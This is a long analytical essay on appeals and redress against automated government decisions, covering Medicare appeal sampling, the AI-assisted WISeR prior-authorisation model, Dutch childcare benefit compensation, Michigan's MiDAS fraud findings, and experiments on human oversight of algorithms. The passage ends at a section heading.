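The judge has heard 50 claims instead of 1,000, but the result is uncertain. With a sample that small, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 47% to 73%, so a fair payment could be anywhere from about $94,000 to $146,000. A sample of 200 would roughly halve the margin of error but take four times the work.

By August 2015 only one appellant had used sampling, for 405 appeals. That is about 40% of a judge's annual workload, so sampling saves time when appellants agree to it. The published statistics do not separate later sampling cases from other decisions, so its full contribution to clearing the backlog is unknown, but nothing suggests it was large.

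Sampling works here because one supplier owns all 1,000 claims. If the judge's sample is representative, overpayment on some claims cancels out underpayment on others. If the claims belonged to 1,000 people, the judge could estimate from the same sample that about 600 of them deserved payment, but could not tell which ones.

### Whose appeals these were

Hospitals, suppliers and other providers filed 93% of the level 3 appeals in 2014. State health agencies filed most of the rest, and patients filed 2,962, or less than 1%. In the first quarter of fiscal 2015, four equipment suppliers and one state agency filed just over half of all appeals.

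These appellants already had much of what individual claimants lack: the medical records, staff who knew the rules and money for lawyers. Their main problem was delay, and they had some protection against it. Medicare could not collect a disputed overpayment until the provider had lost at level 2. If the provider later won, Medicare had to return the money with interest, which was about 10% a year in 2014. A large hospital could usually wait for a decision, but a small supplier might run out of cash first.

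From July 2013 the hearings office moved patients' appeals to the front of the queue, and it decided more of them on time. This was sensible, and there were so few of these appeals that it barely delayed the others.

The bulk remedies would work much less well for the woman whose benefit claim failed because of someone else's tax record. If she settled at 68%, she would lose nearly a third of what the agency owes her, and she has no other claims to make up the loss. The change in the hospital-stay rule is a better model for people like her, because it also helped hospitals that never appealed.

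### WISeR: a denial before the treatment

CMS also tried to reduce appeals by having providers seek approval before treating a patient (prior authorisation). It tested this for power wheelchairs, some ambulance journeys and oxygen therapy, and an official said these trials were part of the reason equipment appeals had fallen by early 2016.

On 1 January 2026 CMS began a much more ambitious version, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. CMS plans to run the model until the end of 2031.

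In its request for applications, CMS offers the companies "a percentage of the savings directly attributed to their model participation", as quoted in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. By contrast, Medicare pays its ordinary contractors the cost of their reviews. CMS added two safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS can also reduce the pay of companies that score badly on quality, and it has said it will penalise high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026).

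The appeal safeguard does little to reduce a company's earnings if few denials are appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the model, puts the companies' share at up to 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. At 20%, a company that denied 100 procedures worth $5,000 each could earn $100,000. If providers or patients appealed 3% of the denials, about the rate for all Medicare claims in 2014, and won every appeal, the company would lose only $3,000.

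The true contest rate could be higher, because these procedures are expensive, but it could also be lower. According to GAO's description of the model in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), Medicare denies the claim that follows a refused request, and the usual appeals process applies to that denial. A doctor therefore has to provide the treatment, bill for it and be refused payment before using the five levels of appeal. If the doctor cancels the procedure, there is no claim to appeal. The doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence, but it goes to the same company.

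The clinicians evidently do not approve every refusal. In Texas, the companies initially approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that AASM, a sleep medicine association, relays from EFF's complaint. On those figures, human review reversed about 58% of the initial refusals. CMS chose the procedures WISeR covers because it suspected they were overused, so EFF's comparison of the 84% with a 92% approval rate in private Medicare plans is a poor one.

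Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved, according to records that EFF obtained. CMS wrote to Virtix on 17 March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". In February, it had told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit for an initial decision was three days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all, which left patients without stated reasons to respond to.

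The companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and the Arizona firm said that technical faults had not affected its clinical reviews. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes for EFF that the records show widespread delays and reports of patient harm, but Hanson points out that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. The delays are better documented. An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks.

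In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) concluded that CMS should have submitted the model to Congress before starting it. In July, the Senate voted against taking up a resolution to repeal the model. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress left the ban out of the temporary spending law it passed, which expires on 11 December.

CMS has not published a count of WISeR appeals, and a low count would not be very reassuring. The recovery auditors reclaimed payments from hospitals that had lawyers and hundreds of similar cases, so the hospitals' appeals created a backlog too large to ignore. A WISeR denial may leave an elderly patient in pain, with a doctor who has less financial reason to appeal because there is no unpaid bill to pursue.

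## Dutch childcare benefits: individual redress for tens of thousands of families

The Medicare backlog shrank partly because hospitals settled their appeals in bulk. The Dutch government instead chose to deal with parents individually when it compensated those whom its tax office had wrongly pursued over childcare benefits. Each parent would have a case handler, a chance to tell their story and a calculation of what the state owed them. By the end of 2025, nearly all of the roughly 70,000 applicants knew whether the state considered them victims. But 8,700 objections were still open, and by June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had asked for further compensation.

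### What software did and what officials did

The Dutch childcare allowance pays part of a family's childcare costs. From 2013 the Tax Administration used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The risk indicators included dual nationality and foreign origin, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. Officials could not see why an application had scored highly. They asked for documents, stopped payments and demanded money back. Like West Bengal's voters, these families had to prove their case to a human decision-maker after software had flagged them.

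The model played no part in many families' cases. The wrongful accusations date back to 2005. In some investigations, officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped its customers' allowances as a group.

Officials also read the law very harshly. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 in a year, and the allowance covered €9,000, leaving her to pay €3,000. If she could prove she had paid only €2,500 of her share, officials reclaimed the whole €9,000. A proportionate correction would have been €375, because the allowance covered 75% of costs and €500 was unproven.

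Parents could object, but some waited years for an answer. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The mother would still have owed €9,000 after a second official reviewed the decision and judges heard her appeal, because they all applied the same rule as the first official.

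The opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard describes what this did to one family in its article on a court case in The Hague, *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The tax office reclaimed, withheld or offset more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, only part of it correctly. It took some of the money from the mother's housing and healthcare allowances. In 2017 it began seizing her wages, which left her €1,359 a month out of gross pay of about €3,718. She said she had lost two homes because of the debts, and the state did not dispute it.

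### A light test, €30,000 and a full assessment

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. Parents had until the end of 2023 to register. A new recovery agency, the Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen, first gave each case a light test, and parents who passed received the €30,000. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 people had registered and the agency had recognised 43,753 of them, according to the finance ministry's progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

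The light test was quick but missed many people. About 14,740 parents failed it but were recognised after the full assessment, and they make up a third of all those recognised. Another 5,286 people failed the test and declined a full assessment. Some of them may also have been victims, since the test was so often wrong about those who continued.

In the full assessment, a personal case handler went through the records year by year, wrote down the parent's account, explained what had happened and apologised to parents the agency recognised as victims. The agency returned the money wrongly taken and added 25% for material damage, plus €500 for every half-year the trouble had lasted.

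For example, a father lost €10,000 in 2013 and got his decision 11 years later. Leaving out interest and legal costs, the formula gives:

*€10,000 + €2,500 + 22 × €500 = €23,500*

He keeps the €30,000 he already has, because the flat sum is also the minimum. If he had lost €40,000, the formula would give €61,000, and he would receive another €31,000.

An independent committee also checked proposed rejections, handling 34,510 cases in all. This protected some parents, but in 2025 the committee disagreed with the agency in just over 3% of cases.

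About 61% of recognised parents received no more than the €30,000 minimum, while 1,864 received over €90,000. The average was about €40,400. Of the parents who received no more than the minimum, 3,337 had taken the flat sum and declined the full assessment. The remaining families, around 23,200, went through the full assessment, but it added nothing to their payment.

The assessment did give parents an explanation, and many seem to have valued that. In the third quarter of 2025, parents who answered the agency's survey rated the assessment 7.1 out of 10 and their case handler 8.2. But hardly any parents had a financial reason to decline the assessment, because they could keep the flat €30,000 payment whatever it found. The payment therefore closed very few cases, unlike the hospitals' settlements.

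The operation also depended on parents coming forward. A smaller group of people were wrongly refused payment plans because officials had accused them of intent or gross negligence over other allowances. The agency finds them in its own records and pays them without an application, and about 4,800 had received money this way by the end of 2025. This is much closer to systemic correction, but the agency could do it only because it could identify these people from its records.

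### Objections replaced assessments in the queue

Parents who disagreed with a decision could object to the agency (internal review), and an advisory committee considered many of the objections. The queue for assessments had nearly disappeared by the end of 2025, but the queue for objections had grown.

| End of year | Waiting for the outcome of a full assessment | Objections still open, all schemes |
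|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33,500 | 7,100 |
| 2024 | 11,800 | 8,600 |
| 2025 | 400 | 8,700 |

In the last four months of 2025 the agency closed about 460 objections a month and received about 450. At that pace, clearing the backlog of 8,700 would take 19 months even if nobody filed a new objection. The agency had hoped to finish the objections against full assessments by the end of 2026.

The agency at least partly upheld 37% of the objections it decided. Almost half of the closed objections ended without a decision, often because the parent and the agency had settled or the parent had withdrawn. In the last four months of 2025, the agency settled 780 objections to full assessments.

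This was hard to speed up because each objection needed a file, and staff had to black out other people's details before sending it. They did this for 13,547 files in 2025. The agency tried giving some lawyers files with fewer deletions in return for confidentiality, but this saved little time, and the lawyers objected that they might not be able to share the contents with their clients. A trial in which an outside firm handled objections also failed to save time, partly because of computer problems. The agency was short of senior lawyers, so it could not easily speed up the work by hiring either.

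A parent who lost an objection could go to court. By the end of 2025, courts had upheld 69 of 1,110 completed appeals (6%) on the substance of a decision. About 45% of the cases ended in an agreement, so that share understates what parents gained from going to court.

### Suing because the answer is late

Dutch law lets people act when a government agency misses a decision deadline. A parent first sends a notice of default, which can lead to a penalty payment. If the agency still doesn't decide, the parent can ask a court to set a new deadline, with a further penalty if the agency misses it.

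Parents had sent 52,163 such notices by the end of 2025 and filed 23,923 lawsuits over late decisions, more than half of them about objections. These notices and lawsuits outnumber the people who registered for compensation because one parent can send or file several. The agency had paid over €59 million in penalties. Courts upheld about 86% of the completed lawsuits over late decisions, but only 6% of appeals against the substance of a decision.

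All this took staff away from the decisions parents were waiting for. If, as I assume, each notice took an hour and each lawsuit five, they would have used about 172,000 hours, or a year's work for 107 people. Even half as many hours would have been a serious loss for an agency with 1,889 full-time posts filled. A court deadline also moves one parent's case forward without adding capacity, so others may wait longer.

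Still, the lawsuits had some value. The agency met most of the court deadlines for full assessments, where it had expanded capacity, but usually missed them for objections and claims for further damage. A parent whose objection had been open for two years had few other ways to get anyone to look at it.

In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalties no longer worked as an incentive, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament. Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen op aanvragen* (2026) reports that on 2 December the court could find no realistic deadline for claims for actual damage, so it will keep giving the agency the standard two weeks. A parent can therefore win an order for a decision within two weeks that nobody expects the agency to obey.

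Most payments that follow a full assessment have been so late that the agency owes statutory interest on them, which requires further decisions. It prepared to make some of these decisions by computer. This seems sensible, since the calculation needs only an amount and some dates, but parents can object to these decisions too.

### Further damage and the Van Dam committee

The formula could not properly compensate a parent who had lost a house, a career or a business. Such parents could file a separate claim for actual damage with a committee, the Commissie Werkelijke Schade, which examined each case individually. It issued about 550 opinions in 2025. According to an estimate in the July letter, finishing the claims this way would have taken at least another ten to twenty years.

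The government had already asked a three-person committee led by Chris van Dam for urgent advice. The letter setting up the committee, published on the government site Officiële bekendmakingen, asked the members to consider criticism from the Council of State. In its other role as an adviser on legislation, the Council had said that a fragmented operation was multiplying decisions, objections and lawsuits. The committee delivered its report, *Minder beloven, meer doen* ("Promise less, do more"), in January 2025, and Rijksoverheid's *Aanbiedingsbrief rapport spoedadviescommissie voortgang hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2025) presents it.

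The committee's main proposal was a single set of rules for damage with two routes, according to the parliamentary motion *Motie van de leden Van Eijk en Vijlbrief* (Van Eijk and Vijlbrief, 2025). The committee also advised the agency to deal first with objections about whether somebody was a victim, to stop compiling enormous personal files, and to settle cases by agreement where possible. It wanted the government to explore abolishing penalty payments in the operation, according to the Dutch Senate's list of ministry papers (Eerste Kamer, 2025). In its reply, the cabinet admitted that the operation was still not doing enough for the parents who had suffered most.

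Ministers adopted much of this. Both new routes use the same set of fixed amounts for different kinds of loss. One belongs to Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up. A parent tells their story to a "listening writer", and the foundation works out the damage from it. The other is MijnHerstel, a government website that opened in December 2025, where parents list their losses themselves.

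A parent whose losses exceed the fixed amounts can ask for an individual calculation, an option the government began opening in the summer of 2026. The parent has to show the size of the loss and that the benefit dispute caused it, so seeking a larger payment involves a heavier administrative burden. Parents can still choose this option after completing one of the other routes, so another queue could easily form.

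The foundation has been far slower than planned. It completed about 1,300 settlements in 2025, although the ministry had budgeted for 14,000. In July 2026 it was handling 7,250 requests. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation was finishing around 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675. At 300 a month, the July caseload alone would take until the middle of 2028 to clear, but the government wants to offer every eligible parent a settlement by the end of 2027.

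MijnHerstel is faster than the foundation but less popular. IamExpat reports a wait of 45 days, compared with 180 at the foundation. By July about 2,300 parents had registered on the site and around 75 had signed a settlement. In September the government began moving parents to the website by default if they had chosen neither route, although they could still switch to the foundation.

In October the state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, wrote to parliament that slow handling of objections and damage claims was putting the 2027 goal under pressure, according to 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). At a debate two days later she said a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The foundation was so short of writers that she invited people listening to the debate to apply, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie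 sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Some members of parliament suggested handling simpler cases first, and Palmen replied that the agency was already doing this.

### A fast flat sum or a slow individual one

Recognised parents received an average of €40,400 after a full assessment. If the government had paid each of them that amount, compensation at that stage would have cost the same, and nobody would have had to calculate individual amounts. But the 26,532 parents who got €30,000 or less would each have received at least €10,400 more, and the 1,864 who got over €90,000 would each have received at least €49,600 less. Parents in the second group had generally suffered the largest reclaims or the longest disputes.

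Claims for further damage show that a flat sum can cover very little of what badly affected families lost. Among 1,411 settlements that the foundation reached after its pilot phase, about two-thirds added more than €60,000 to what the parent had already received. The mother in the Hague case eventually got €197,092, all of which she said went on debts. €30,000 would have covered only a small fraction of her damage. The parents in these cases chose to claim, so their losses are probably well above average.

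Paying everyone who applied would have removed the need to decide who was a victim. Paying €30,000 to each of the 25,800 applicants the agency had not recognised as victims by the end of 2025 would have cost another €775 million. That looks small compared with the cost of the whole operation, but many more people would surely have applied if applying had guaranteed €30,000.

The existing checks may also have been too generous. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute concerns parents whose allowance officials had stopped for not responding to letters. The agency could not show that the tax office had sent those letters, and it could treat stopping an allowance without individual assessment as evidence of bias. It had not used a database of sent letters that government auditors later found reliable.

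Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. The database shows that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied, and the agency often had several reasons for recognising someone. The agency did not record missing replies as a separate ground, so Palmen said it could count such cases only by repeating every assessment, which she refused to do. Her objection is a good reason not to treat the 20,000 figure as established, but it also means the government can't show the true number is small. At €30,000 each, 20,000 mistaken payments would total at least €600 million.

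In March the ministry told parliament that it had budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, according to Eerste Kamer (2026). That is about €258,000 per recognised parent. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that the budget was approaching €12 billion by October.

By the end of 2025 the agency had paid just over €1.7 billion through the flat sum and the full assessments, according to ministry answers copied on berthub.eu. The state also wrote off about €1.06 billion in debts that families owed to public bodies, and the agency paid more than 115,000 children up to €10,000 each. Municipal help with housing, work and health cost another €300 million in 2025. IamExpat reports that affected children and young people in Amsterdam wait an average of 15 months for this help.

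I think the government should have offered an extra payment to parents willing to close their case after the light test. Parents with modest losses might have taken €35,000 or €40,000, freeing case handlers to help the families who had lost most. But a parent in debt may accept too little just to pay the rent. Free legal advice and several months to decide would reduce that risk, although advice also takes time.

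### What parents asked for

Palmen told NPO Radio 1 that parents want closure because their lives have been on hold for so many years. This is second-hand evidence, but parents in the agency's survey also complained that objections took very long. Most respondents found the staff sympathetic and helpful, but only a minority thought the final decision did justice to their situation.

About four in five parents have chosen the foundation over the website, although both apply the same principles and the foundation takes much longer. Many probably want someone to hear their story, and others may not trust a government website after what happened to them. The official parents' committee was also worried about how quickly the ministry had built the website, and in November 2025 the committee advised starting with a small number of parents. The ministry opened the site to everybody at once so that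 parents who disliked the foundation's method would have an alternative.

Some of the children whom authorities removed from affected families want an explanation more than a payment. Recent estimates put the number removed at nearly 5,000. The scandal played a large part in many of these removals, but its effects are hard to separate from those of poverty and family stress. About 300 of the children recently asked parliament to have their files reassessed. EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* reports that researchers at the University of Groningen have been ready to do this since 2022, but that the government has not agreed.

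Children may also bring more claims for compensation. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague ruled that the state must compensate the three children of the mother who had lost two homes. Each child had already received a fixed payment of €6,000 or €8,000, but the court held that these payments were support and did not replace compensation for actual damage. It called the case exceptional, and other children would have to prove both that the state had been careless towards them and that they had suffered losses. The agency knows of 122,715 children in affected families, so if 1% of them sued, the courts would have more than 1,200 new cases to examine individually.

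## What is known about how human reviewers decide

Agencies publish how many decisions their reviewers change, but seldom how many the reviewers should have changed. Michigan's unemployment agency produced unusually useful figures because it rechecked 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the findings made by software alone and 44% of those that an investigator had also handled. Much of this gap may come from how the agency sorted and rechecked the cases rather than from what the investigators added.

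### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed unemployment benefits dishonestly. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, the software compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software averaged the quarter's pay over 13 weeks, as Robodebt did with annual earnings. This could make people appear to have been working while they were claiming benefits.

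MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, the system recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if she gave certain answers, such as that she had needed the money or that someone else had filed the claim for her, even if she denied giving false information. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

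The final results come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The figures in the last column are its percentages multiplied by the number of cases.

| Who handled the original case | Cases rechecked | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
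| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

Altogether, the recheck reversed about 44,100 findings that would otherwise have stood, or 70% of the cases. Appeals had resolved only another 4,955 cases from the same period, around 7% of the total.

People often quote a higher error rate for the software, 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) reported when the agency had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases. If all 22,427 are among the 40,195 cases in the final count, the agency overturned about 74% of the rest.

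A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. For Cahoo, the difference between a mistake and fraud amounted to $28,380.

### Why the two groups are hard to compare

Michigan's program did not refer cases to investigators at random, so the cases they received may have differed from the others from the start. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) reports that cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. The lower reversal rate might therefore reflect what claimants told staff rather than better judgment by staff.

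The rules for the recheck probably widened the gap too. Examiners overturned every finding that was based on a claimant's failure to respond. The federal Department of Labor had found that most of the fraud cases it examined were automated decisions against people who had not returned the questionnaire. If, for example, 70% of the software's findings were of this kind, examiners would have reached the 85% reversal rate by reversing all of those and only half of the rest. The software's other findings would then have been upheld almost as often as the investigators' findings were.

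Wage averaging causes a similar problem. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of these reversals concerned wages averaged over a quarter, a method the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Examiners reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often failed to supply them. Many reversals therefore show only that the agency had too little evidence, not whether the person had been working.

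The labels separating software-only cases from the rest are also doubtful. The final count classified 64% of the rechecked cases as software-only, but the agency estimated in the litigation that only about 14.8% of the findings potentially came from full automation. Staff could carry out any stage of a case except generating the questionnaire, so cases could range from mostly manual to almost entirely automatic.

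A person may have done little more than open the fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes three cases that a staff member opened. The records attribute the later stages to the computer, which completed them within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decisions.

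The 44% figure is more informative than the gap. People had handled about 9,900 findings that the agency later withdrew. The court records suggest this happened because staff had to apply the same "logic trees" as the software, so an examiner who received no reply also had to find fraud.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to change its culture, in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the punishment was too harsh. The firm wanted examiners to review the system's recommendations, but they would have needed a manager's approval to disagree. A busy examiner could have saved time by agreeing.

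Once the rules changed, staff at the same agency reversed most of the findings. Some staff also looked for facts missing from the first decision. In 15% of the reversals recorded by May 2017, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, it had received the information after making the decision but had not yet considered it. So the rules reviewers had to apply and the evidence they could obtain probably mattered more than whether a person was present.

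Michigan stopped the automated fraud decisions in August 2015 and later banned findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated decisions stopped.

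### Following the computer or following a hunch

Experiments avoid the sorting problem because researchers can randomly assign who sees which advice. Their results do not support the idea that people simply obey computers.

Three Dutch experiments, published together in 2023, tested for automation bias. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more inclined to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's.

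The second study, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people accept advice when it fits what they already believe. It happened with both human and algorithmic advice.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, showed neither pattern. This is encouraging, but the experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal had made Dutch officials acutely aware of discrimination by algorithms. They may have been unusually careful, and nobody knows how long such care lasts.

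In *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust, which casts some doubt on laws that rely on explanations to improve oversight.

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would stop an algorithm from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done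 timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. The first decided alone. The second received advice from a "fair" algorithm that ignored gender and nationality, and the third received advice from a "generic" algorithm that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

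Participants followed both algorithms about equally, and not very closely. Even when the algorithm rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a computer's advice, rather than automation bias.

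The generic algorithm still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair algorithm and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic algorithm also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. Although the participants often disagreed with the algorithm, a small influence on each choice was enough to change the overall pattern.

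EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first conclusion well. It is weaker evidence about appeals, because the professionals saw only the kinds of facts that the generic algorithm used. They could not call an applicant or ask for a document, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had chosen well. In interviews, some asked for such feedback and for clearer guidance on when to overrule the computer.

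In a newer experiment at the University of Washington, people copied a biased system more closely. Participants picked three of five candidates for interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, and their names or affiliations signalled their race. Participants had no obvious reason to reject advice about equally qualified candidates, so they may have used it to break the tie. The same may happen in close benefit cases, but it would not in a case with a plain factual mistake.

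These results complicate the British regulator's advice to record how often reviewers accept the software's output. An acceptance rate near 100% is a useful warning sign, but a lower rate is weak evidence that reviewers are correcting mistakes. Suppose software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and two reviewers each overrule it 10 times. One overrules exactly the 10 mistakes, leaving no errors. The other follows hunches unrelated to the facts, correcting one mistake and reversing nine correct decisions, which leaves 18 errors. Both accept 90% of the software's output, so an agency can tell them apart only by checking which decisions they changed.

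### Green's objection to oversight laws

Green (2022) argues that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms give people a false sense of security. He had surveyed 40 such policies for a 2021 draft, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He says the evidence suggests that people cannot do the job these policies assign to them. If so, requiring oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe to adopt and lets the agency and the software company avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

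Time pressure makes review harder. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) relays Green's comments to the *Financial Times* about Google's reviews of banned Gmail accounts, where overseers have many cases and little time. The hypothetical official who approves a benefit refusal every 90 seconds has the same problem.

Green proposes two-stage institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it won approval.

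Human reviewers do sometimes overrule a computer on a large scale. Those who reviewed European passenger data rejected most of the software's matches. According to the Dutch police study, officers' willingness to trust their own judgment could help correct faulty recommendations, but it also limits how far a fair algorithm can correct a biased officer.

A better reply to Green's criticism is that most of these experiments test people who receive advice before deciding, and who have little information that the computer lacks. Reviewers on appeal may have payslips, medical letters or an explanation from the person concerned. Reviewers with such evidence do not need to be better than the software at weighing the same facts. Green's criticism is therefore very strong against officials routinely signing refusals, but much weaker against appeals that allow new evidence.

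Green's proposal would also leave a gap for individuals. Even a well-tested system with public approval makes mistakes, and a person harmed by one needs somebody with the power to correct it. Public approval doesn't guarantee a sound design either, since Australia's aged care algorithm had detailed legislation behind it. Still, the demand for evidence seems right. An agency that relies on reviewers could give them files containing known errors and count how many they find. Very few agencies appear to have published such a test.

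### What disability appeals reveal

Ordinary appeals provide far more data than experiments, but the data are harder to interpret. In the British disability benefit figures, tribunals overturned 65% of the cases they heard, while internal reconsideration changed 16%. This does not necessarily mean that tribunals are four times as good at finding mistakes.

The tribunal overturn rate is not a safe guide to how often reconsideration leaves people with a wrong decision, because those who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. About 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal, so 1,000 of them would produce 340 appeals. If tribunals heard all of these and overturned 65%, 221 people would win. Assuming tribunals were always right, the share of the 1,000 reconsiderations that left the person with a wrong decision would be 22% if every wronged person appealed, and 65% if the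 strength of a case had no influence on who appealed. The tribunal statistics are consistent with any share in that range.

The actual range is even less certain because about a third of appeals had not reached a tribunal decision. Some people were waiting, others had withdrawn, and the department sometimes improves its offer before the hearing. Tribunals may also see new evidence, so they can overturn decisions that were reasonable based on the original file.

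In Michigan, judges reversed or changed 41% of the unemployment agency's decisions that came before them in the year to September 2016. The same caution applies to this figure, since the agency pointed out that hearings often bring out facts it had not received.

American disability hearings allow a more direct comparison, because different judges hear similar claims. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. The office examined hearings from fiscal years 2007 to 2015 and adjusted for differences between claimants.

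Suppose two judges at the extremes decided the same 100 typical claims, and one approved 46 more than the other. They would disagree about at least 46 claims. If each claim has a right answer, one judge must be wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of them would make 23 or more mistakes. Many disability cases are close enough for reasonable judges to differ, most pairs of judges would be closer to each other than these two, and the figures are old. Still, the figures show that a person's chance of success may depend heavily on which reviewer decides the case, even when reviewers are independent, hold hearings and have the full file.

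Software can reduce that variation by making officials work through every case the same way. Examiners who make the first decision on an American disability claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them through the five steps that the regulations require, using set screens and compulsory fields, and generates a standard explanation of the decision. If the claimant appeals, judges read that explanation as part of the record.

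Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that such a tool can also limit what reviewers learn. Suppose an examiner suspects that a man with migraines would miss too many days to keep a job. If the screens offer no practical way to develop that reasoning, the explanation will leave it out. A federal court reading the file later cannot tell whether the examiner rejected the idea, never thought of it or had nowhere to record it.

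The Social Security Administration has used eCAT's design to control how examiners apply the rules. With version 9.0, it stopped them from inadvertently deciding cases under one medical and vocational rule, without amending the regulation. Talbert gives a starker example from immigration, where releases fell by half, by one estimate, after officials removed the release recommendation from a tool used in detention decisions.

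The immigration example is stronger because an entire outcome disappeared. Talbert doesn't estimate how many claimants lost because of eCAT's screens, which may have helped some claimants by preventing examiners from using the wrong rule. A judge who holds a hearing can also ask the man about his migraines directly. The risk is greatest when a reviewer works only from the file, as many internal reviewers do, because the software that shaped the first decision also shaped the evidence the reviewer uses to check it.

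### Feeling heard and getting the right answer

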